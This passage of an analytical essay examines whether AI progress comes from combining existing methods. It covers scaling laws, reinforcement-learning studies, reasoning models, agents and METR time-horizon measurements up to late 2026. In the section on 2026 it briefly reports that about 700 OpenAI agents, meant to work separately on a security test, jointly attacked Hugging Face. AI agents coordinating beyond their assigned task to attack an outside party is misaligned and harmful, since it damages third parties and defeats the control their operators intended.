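The dispute also covers only tasks for which somebody had written a test. In 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay on the progress of language models, forecast that models as large as Google's PaLM would gain new capabilities once developers trained them on enough data. It added that people might not know what the capabilities were, because so few would be able to try the models. The essay also predicted at least one "who ordered that?" shift within about two years. This forecast, made a year before Nesov's, did not specify what kind of advance to expect.

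Its author later thought that the launch of ChatGPT had fulfilled the prediction about a shift. But by the author's own account, ChatGPT was a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web interface, and what surprised everyone was its popularity. One could reasonably say that this wasn't a new capability. Forecasts of unspecified advances are easy to score generously afterwards, so it helps to have tests that people chose in advance.

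### Predicting a task from smaller models

If task scores depended on loss in a simple way, developers could predict a large model's scores by testing a few small models. Gadre and colleagues tried this on 46 tasks. Lourie and colleagues reexamined the results and found that only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to fit the kind of curve researchers use for such predictions.

On some of the other 28 tasks, scores got worse as models grew, or improved for a while and then declined. On others, the scores were too noisy to be useful or showed no trend. On the "breakthrough" tasks, scores stayed low and then rose steeply. Only the breakthroughs are the kind of surprise Nesov has in mind. The 39% figure is therefore decent evidence that developers don't know in advance what a larger model will do well, but weaker evidence that the surprises will be good ones.

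Some of the irregularity comes from how the experiments were set up. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a separate study by Magnusson and colleagues. On one, a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell as scale increased in Gadre's results but improved smoothly in Magnusson's. The two groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On another, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's results seemed to show no trend because the models were too similar in loss. Gadre's results, which covered a wider range of models, did show a trend. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may eventually make such predictions reliable.

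Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that two models pretrained on the same data have about the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even when they differ in size or design. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on this finding and add that it holds even for capabilities that are hard to know in advance. A developer can then predict that the next model will have a lower loss, and therefore further capabilities, without being able to list them. This is probably the best experimental support for Nesov's "unspecified character".

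The condition about data matters, though. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written essays on AI scaling, imagines a model trained on Wikipedia plus an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its loss would keep falling as it trained on more nursery rhymes, but it wouldn't become much more useful. Ord suspects that something similar is happening in milder form, because models of GPT-4's generation had already been trained on most of the books ever written, and what remains is mostly of lower quality. This is a conjecture about why bigger models have impressed him less, and he accepts that the scaling law may still hold.

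### Which methods made training cheaper

Better methods can lower the loss without any extra compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less compute than in 2012 to reach the same level of performance. To find which methods were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute-equivalent gain of each one. The gain is 10 if switching to a new method lets developers reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute.

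Their first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system and measure how much worse it performs. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and varied components such as the procedure that adjusts the parameters and how the network represents word order. Most changes improved training efficiency by a factor of less than 2. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of network commonly used for language before the transformer.

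Multiplying the methods' separate gains gives 21.7, nearly three times the actual gain from combining them. The methods evidently overlap, so adding one already provides part of the benefit of another.

A gain of 7.9 times is far below 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some methods help more at larger scales. They trained LSTMs with up to about 20 million parameters and transformers with up to about 29 million. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy level of loss (the same number as before, by coincidence), and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A modern transformer and one without four of the improvements made since 2017 scaled at almost the same rate, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at every size.

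They then extended these trends to the largest training runs of 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352× |
| Better division of compute between parameters and data | 3.7× |
| Methods that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The changes in the first two rows account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, which counts every tenfold gain equally.

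The figure of 352 is the least certain, because it extends a trend from tiny models to training runs of about 10²² operations, where a small error in the slope would make a large difference. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two changes still account for most of the explained progress if the difference in slope is 25% larger or smaller than they measured. But they acknowledge that a more thorough search for good settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers. This is a serious possibility, because it can take hundreds of combinations of settings to find out how small models really scale.

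In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues had looked for methods that change the slope and found a negligible effect. They inferred this from a statistical model of past results. Gundlach's group compared the two types of network directly, which gives better evidence about the transformer within the range of sizes they tested.

The totals also differ, since 22,000 is 6.5 times 3,360. Better data, which Gundlach's group did not test, could explain some of the difference. The earlier estimate may also be too high. Whitfill argued that correcting for the link between a model's compute and its measured efficiency could reduce that estimate about tenfold, to below 3,360.

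A measure of algorithmic progress can rise when nobody is improving the algorithms. If developers keep using the same kind of transformer and only increase the compute, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary transformer. A chart of "algorithmic progress" that starts in 2012 could keep rising for years after the field ran out of new methods, as long as compute continued to grow. People who forecast AGI by extending such a chart are counting some of the scaling twice.

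Benson-Tilsen could cite these results as partial support for his view, since one design change, the switch to the transformer, mattered more than all the small ones combined. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new designs. But the transformer may not be the kind of deep idea about intelligence that he has in mind. Researchers had already added attention, its central mechanism, to older networks. The transformer's inventors kept attention and removed the part that processed words one after another, which looks quite a lot like tinkering.

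Efficiency is also an incomplete measure of what new methods contribute, because it only covers things that models could already do. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown reported a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of image recognition over seven years, but thought this number might strongly underestimate progress. Producing a new capability with older methods would have taken an astronomical amount of compute, and efficiency charts don't include the improvement that made it feasible.

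### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

Gundlach's study stops at methods from 2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which produced the reasoning models. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to study how this training scales. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

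A score can't exceed 100%, so they fitted a curve that flattens out:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start of training. R_max is the ceiling that R(C) approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to R_max, and s sets how steeply the curve rises.

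Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 10,000 GPU-hours and s = 1. It scores 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 100,000, and just under 60% after a million. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points, and the next adds only about 3.

The real curves were regular enough to predict. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely forecast the results of the next 50,000. This is a clear case of levelling off, in which developers who keep the same recipe will gain less and less from adding compute.

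But the ceiling depends on the recipe. Doing the network's last calculation with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs differed by only about 2 points. Letting the model write longer chains of reasoning slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance using one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The researchers built their final recipe, ScaleRL, entirely from methods others had already published, and it had a higher ceiling than four widely used alternatives.

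Tinkering can therefore move developers to a better curve when the present one flattens, which scaling alone can't do. It isn't clear how long they can keep doing this. When the researchers removed single components from the finished recipe, the ceiling hardly moved, and most of the loss was in efficiency. They also tested the models on problems from the same collection used for training, so a higher ceiling on those problems needn't mean a higher ceiling on other tasks.

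Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later tested the curve outside the training material in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two versions of the Qwen model for 200 steps, one on mathematics and the other on mathematics and programming. They fitted both the flattening curve and a straight line, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and then continued to step 350. The two fits were nearly the same up to step 200. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off. Forecasts were good for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning.

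### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only be more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. The difference matters for AGI because, if reinforcement learning only makes models more reliable, pretraining sets the limit of what they can do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, the models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then did better. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by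 about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts. After training, it solves one of them 60% of the time and the other never, so its average success rate with one attempt rises from 1% to 30%. With 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve 72% of them on average. The trained model would solve only 50%, because it would almost certainly solve the first problem but never the second.

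With so many attempts, a model might also reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one valid line of reasoning. They concluded that the trained models were using solutions that the base models could already produce. Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning. But it doesn't help whoever has the strongest model, since there is no stronger one to learn from.

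Liu and colleagues reported the opposite result in ProRL (2025). They trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. As Khatri and colleagues summarise it, the longer training uncovered solution strategies that the base model didn't have. Wen and colleagues objected to judging models by the final answer alone, and showed that the comparison can change when researchers also check the reasoning.

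The most recent test suggests that both sides were right about the tasks they looked at. Cheng and colleagues gave models from the Qwen and Gemma families up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The most common result, especially in mathematics, matched what Yue's group had found: training improved success with one attempt but reduced it with 1,024. But on a task called BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, training Qwen on mathematics raised its success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. The training data also mattered, since adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems reversed the direction of the change on a set of programming contests.

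They also compared the strategies Qwen used before and after training, on 240 questions with 16 answers each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 answers. These strategies may not reflect new abilities, because 16 answers are too few to show that the base model never uses a strategy. If it used a strategy in 5% of its answers, there would still be a 44% chance that none of the 16 included it.

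Cheng's group also proved, for a simplified model with a fixed set of strategies, that training can increase or reduce the number of problems solved in a given number of attempts just by changing how often the model picks each strategy. Solving more problems after training therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned anything new. Proving that it has would be hard with any finite number of attempts, because an ability that appears once in a million attempts looks the same as one that doesn't exist.

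For many purposes the distinction may not matter much. A person who can't check 1,024 answers gets no benefit from a base model that is right once in a thousand attempts. Reliability also makes longer tasks possible, as the table of token accuracies shows, so training that only makes a model more reliable can still produce what looks like a new capability. But Benson-Tilsen doubts that such a process could ever supply a really new idea, and pass@k on problems with known answers can't settle that.

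### What each further gain costs

Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 how much developers would have to scale up reinforcement learning to get a given improvement. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. One chart plots the score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used for inference.

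OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could see that each chart covered roughly a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, a slope about half as steep. At these rates, going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Ord found some confirmation in a later chart for o1 and o3, where 10,000 times as much training compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

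Developers could afford such increases at first because they started from little. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, ten times as much of it raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought the leading companies were nearing this point. From other rough estimates, he calculated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, and concluded that scaling it up could bring little further improvement.

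Inference has better returns, but someone has to pay for it each time the model is used. Ord attributed most of the gain of the first reasoning models to chains of thought about 30 times as long, which the models had learned to use productively in training. He regards this as giving a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent. The distinction isn't sharp, because a model that can't use extra time well gains little from it. Still, some recent capabilities are expensive to use widely because they depend on this extra time.

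The estimate applies only when developers follow a fixed recipe. Ord says he is describing progress from "just adding more GPUs", and that improvements in method are a separate matter. In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, a single change in numerical precision raised the ceiling by 9 points without a 10,000-fold increase in compute. But their curves are less favorable to scaling than his in one respect, because a recipe with a ceiling of 61% on a test will never reach 80%, however much compute is used. Ord's straight lines can't continue forever either, and he presumes that they are the middle of a longer S-shaped curve.

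Some of Ord's readers questioned his view that scaling up pretraining had also stalled. One pointed out that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI pretrained with about ten times the compute of GPT-4, scored ten times as high on a test of real software problems. Readers also suggested that companies might be spending on reinforcement learning only because it brought more improvement for the money at the time. Ord replied that GPT-4.5 had improved by about half the scale of one benchmark, whereas GPT-4 had forced people to write entirely new benchmarks. He acknowledged that this evidence is subjective.

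Nesov defended pretraining on different grounds before OpenAI released GPT-5. He argued that many of the models people compared with GPT-4.5 had probably used about a third of its compute, and that nobody should expect a threefold increase to be very impressive. He expected the systems of 2028 to 2030 to have 120 to 250 times the compute of GPT-4.5, and thought people could infer little about the effect of a 120-fold increase from a threefold one. This is a fair point, but the case for large future gains still rests on the scaling law, which predicts a model's loss but not how useful the model will be.

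### Combinations that nobody has tried

Nesov's argument is mainly about combinations that researchers haven't tested, and experiments on single methods give only limited evidence about those. An ablation measures what a component adds to one system. The precision fix, for example, greatly improved the starting recipe of Khatri and colleagues but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model trained with their finished recipe. It helped again when they trained a larger model with the finished recipe. If they had tested it only on the 8-billion-parameter model with the finished recipe, they might have dropped it.

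Two methods that are useless separately but valuable together would look like failures if each were tested alone. To find them, researchers would have to test combinations, which soon takes too much compute. The ScaleRL recipe has eight components. Removing them one at a time takes eight runs, or 128,000 GPU-hours at 16,000 hours per run. Testing every combination would take 256 runs and about 4.1 million GPU-hours, ten times as much as the whole study used.

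The experiments also test only methods that had already succeeded, not the hundreds of ideas that researchers tried for a week and abandoned. They therefore measure how much the successful methods contributed, but not what fraction of attempts succeeded, which Nesov's forecast depends on. Even among these successful methods, most of the gains in Gundlach's ablations were small, which is a reason for caution about the forecast.

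Small experiments may also fail to show how well a method works at larger scale. The transformer had only a modest lead over the LSTM in the smallest experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods could make small models worse and large ones better. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes some early researchers who had the right idea when they trained a single model on several kinds of data, such as text and images, but lacked the data and compute to make it work. At the time, people who adjusted existing image networks got better results. The paper also describes automated searches for better network designs, which used a great deal of compute when developers could have done better by scaling up a standard model.

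So there may be more good combinations left than small experiments suggest, including some that researchers have tried and rejected. Finding them would mean testing them on large models, which few organisations can afford to do more than a handful of times.

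## The record since 2023: new methods and measured capability

By December 2026, enough time had passed to test Nesov's forecast of advances "for at least a few years". The test is easy to pass in one respect, because Benson-Tilsen also expected some advances. But the forecast would have failed if the best systems of late 2026 were only slightly better than GPT-4. And if the improvement had come from a new theory of intelligence rather than from combining existing parts, Nesov would have been right for the wrong reason.

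### Tool use and long context

A language model on its own can only produce text. To give it a tool, developers describe in words what the tool does and how to request it. When the model writes a request in the right format, an ordinary program runs the search or calculation and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues writing with that result included.

This combined language models with software that had existed for decades, and surprised few people in the field. OpenAI had trained a model to browse the web in 2021. In June 2023, a month before Nesov's comment, it gave outside programmers a standard way to connect GPT-4 to their own software. Models could now look up recent facts, do exact arithmetic, and run the programs they wrote. Running programs became much more important later, because it lets a model find some of its own mistakes.

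A model's context is the text it can take into account at once. The standard GPT-4 could handle 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could handle a million tokens in February 2024. An ordinary transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a context 122 times as long needs about 15,000 times as many comparisons. Engineers made such long contexts practical by spreading the work over many chips and storing fewer of the intermediate results.

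Longer contexts were easier to predict than what models would do with them. Google's researchers gave Gemini a grammar book and word list for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Gemini then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

Many people were unimpressed by this period. About a year after GPT-4, one LessWrong user complained that chain-of-thought (having a model reason step by step), external memory and very long contexts hadn't improved things that much. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) was unsure whether scaling would keep working, and expected powerful AI by 2040 or much sooner if it did and much later if it didn't. Within a year, OpenAI had turned chain-of-thought into the most important new method since GPT-4.

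### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 but kept most of the recipe secret. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its own recipe with a model called R1 in January 2025. Its experimental version, R1-Zero, is the easiest to follow. DeepSeek took a pretrained model and had it write a group of answers to each problem. In simplified form, a program then gave each answer a reward r of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the training procedure compared it with the rest of the group:

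advantage = (r − average r in the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the reasoning behind the right answers more likely and the reasoning behind the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems the model can already solve occasionally.

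During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also became longer, and it started rechecking its work, though DeepSeek had not given it human-written examples of this.

All the parts already existed. Researchers had been asking models to reason step by step since 2022, reinforcement learning was decades old, and AlphaZero had learned from games, where a program can determine who won. But nobody had made the combination work this well on a general language model. This combination is the clearest example since 2023 of the kind of advance Nesov described.

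The advance wasn't a complete surprise. Noam Brown, who had built poker programs, had found that letting one think for 20 seconds about a hand helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. In July 2023 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to try to make such methods work generally. Most outsiders could have predicted only that some advance would come, but at least one expert had a good idea of where to look.

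### What limits each method

Demski's argument in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* depends on each training method having a limit, with human data limiting what a model can learn by imitation and human judgement limiting what it can learn from human feedback. Neither limit applies directly when a program checks the answers, because the program can confirm a solution that no human has written and that few people could assess.

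Demski began with a simpler argument, that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it wouldn't be odd, because these systems learn mostly from human data. Demski accepted this and relied instead on his argument about ceilings. OpenAI had changed its approach in November 2022 and again in September 2024, so he expected developers to change approach again when returns diminished.

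Demski thinks the next ceiling could be what he calls the deductive closure of human knowledge, which is everything that follows from combining things people already know. The ceiling after that might be an inductive closure, which adds whatever one can infer from patterns in the data. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues found an example of such inference. They trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function, and the model could sometimes write out the function's code.

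Benson-Tilsen asked what justifies the induction, since models' success at many new tasks doesn't imply that their successors will perform truly novel ones. Someone at a live debate between the two men made a related objection, that Demski could suggest a fix for every weakness Benson-Tilsen named but should expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that AI developers don't need to foresee every problem because they can keep trying after they fail.

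This is a good defence of tinkering while funding lasts. But Demski's evidence that developers will find a way past the next limit is two successes, 22 months apart.

### The wall of late 2024

In November 2024, two months after o1 came out, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

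OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Some users liked its writing, but smaller reasoning models easily beat it in competition mathematics. It was also very expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API less than five months later.

Ord separates three claims that people conflated when they said scaling had stalled: that the scaling law had broken, that companies had stopped increasing pretraining compute, and that each tenfold increase in compute had become less useful. GPT-4.5 is evidence mainly about the third. It used about ten times the compute of GPT-4 and improved on it less than people had hoped, but it didn't show that the loss had stopped falling.

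The reports of a wall were wrong as a forecast for the field. Epoch AI later estimated, with data up to December 2025, that capabilities had been improving about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, so the faster period began seven months before those reports. Journalists had described a real problem with one method, but developers were already moving money to another.

### Agents that work for hours

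An agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, such as editing a file, reads the result and chooses the next action. When the context fills up, the surrounding software, called a scaffold or harness, summarises the earlier work or keeps notes so that the model can continue.

In the spring of 2023, people tried running GPT-4 in a loop with an open-source program called AutoGPT. It attracted a lot of attention, but it often got stuck or repeated itself. Errors compound over the steps of a task, as they do over the tokens of an answer. An agent that can't recover from mistakes finishes 12% of 20-step tasks if it gets each step right 90% of the time, and 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. Reasoning models made fewer mistakes and were better at noticing the ones they made. By the time Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, running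 a model in a loop had become useful.

Researchers therefore can't permanently rule out a combination after one failure, because it may work when one of its parts improves. This favours Nesov's view, since the pool of useful experiments includes retries of failed combinations as well as untried ones.

Some people had forecast this advance. A LessWrong commenter in the GPT-4 era expected significant progress on long-term memory and exploratory work within one to three years, perhaps "with a few years of tinkering and experimentation". He said he would admit to being totally wrong if it hadn't happened within four.

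### What 2026 added

New methods are harder to identify in 2026 because the leading companies publish little about how they train their models. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its previous top family, Opus. Developers also used many agents at once. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that around 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in a joint attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately on a security test. Coordination on this scale is also an advance of an unspecified kind.

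Companies also used AI much more in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep these agents for three months.

Larger models, groups of agents and AI assistants for programmers all extend earlier work. None is clearly a new training method as significant as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

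### One number for capability

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimated the pace after April 2024 at about 15 points a year, and a later fit gives about 14 points a year since September 2024. The average from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra was about 16 points a year. The index shows one clear increase in pace and roughly steady growth since.

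Steady growth in the index may not mean steady growth in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of capability has units of equal size, unlike the Celsius scale for temperature. Nobody knows whether the step from 150 to 155 is as big an improvement as the step from 130 to 135. Claims that AI progress is speeding up, slowing down or making a big leap need a scale with equal units. Lewis's objection doesn't affect the finding that the newer models do far more of the tested tasks than GPT-4 did.

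### Time horizons

METR's measure has more intuitive units. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. They timed experts on a set of tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results. One way to write this kind of curve is

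P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If b = 1 and h = 4 hours, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for four hours.

METR (2026) revised the estimates in January with a larger set of tasks:

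| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |

In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent figures by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years.

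The growth rate depends on the period and the choice of tasks. In METR's January revision, the doubling time was about 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. With the previous set of tasks, the figure from 2024 was 109 days. The revision also raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models. It had 31 tasks that it estimated would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond them, and METR has to extend the fitted curve past its data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

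Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reason given was that companies had been increasing reinforcement learning from a small base, and couldn't keep doing so once it took up a sizeable share of their compute. The old tasks were too easy to test this forecast.

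METR published harder ones in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added evidence about the skills needed for AI research, and warned in their full title that these skills are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

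### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to explore small game-like environments and work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of the environments. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness, which gives the fairest comparison between models.

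With a different harness (the software around the model) that used OpenAI's features for managing context, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day, 37 percentage points higher. That is a striking gain from tinkering, though it may depend heavily on the type of game.

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% took six months, on a test whose designers had tried to find something models couldn't do. This counts against the idea that models improve only on tests that existed when their training began. But developers may have trained specifically for this kind of problem once the test existed, and the ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

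### Is progress speeding up again?

In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research but considered this number very uncertain.

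If METR is right, AI is now speeding up the search for further combinations, something Nesov's argument did not require. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found informative, saying it could help competitors. One sceptic therefore said the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR also wanted far more concrete evidence to be public.

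Several other explanations fit at least part of the data:

- The starting point may be unusually low. METR itself says that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been slower than normal.
- Anthropic may have had one big success. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that a jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits quite well.
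- Progress may simply have become easier. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says some of the speed-up came from better returns to research, such as those from reinforcement learning, and not from more research effort.
- Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and was spending more.

Growth in training compute was not the cause, since METR is confident that it hadn't sped up. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models can still argue for a single step at Mythos with no other change in pace. Scores for unreleased models make this much less plausible. But the ECI, which covers released models from all companies, has stayed close to its trend since 2024, so a doubling at one company isn't yet visible across the field.

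### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Benson-Tilsen had earlier objected to measuring progress this way. He argued that developers train models on short, clear tasks with easily checked answers, which are also the tasks that most easily impress people. The models are therefore, in a sense, trained to seem more impressive than they are. He expects AI to move gradually from short tasks with clear feedback towards long ones with unclear feedback. METR's chart shows very fast growth in the length of tasks models can complete, but nearly all of its software tasks have clear feedback.

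METR similarly cautions that its tasks come with complete instructions and can be scored by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. Its researchers found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. The chart has nevertheless become the standard evidence for fast progress. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's tasks the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, a remark cited in Transformer's critique of the chart, *Against the METR graph*.

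In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the benchmark with data on real work inside AI companies. He reports that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. At Google the figure is about nine minutes. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because people who know a project work faster than the outsiders it timed.

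Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, likewise sees progress as steady rather than accelerating.

OpenAI's own figures look more favourable. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. One can reconcile this with Naam's result by fitting METR's type of curve to these numbers, treating the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

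| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| b (how fast success falls with length) | 1.0 | 0.66 |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents had become much more likely to complete long tasks, but were still about as likely to fail short ones. The calculation is rough, because each curve is fitted to only two data points and the 80% horizon is well outside the range they cover. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly luck, since he adjusted the data and the figures in the table are unadjusted. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam and OpenAI were describing different parts of the same curve.

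Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. An average across such tasks can rise because the agents get better, or because researchers give them more of the work they are good at.

Naam's data are a strong reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary work. They are weaker evidence that progress has stalled, because the success rate on longer tasks rose substantially in seven months.

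### Applying Nesov's signs

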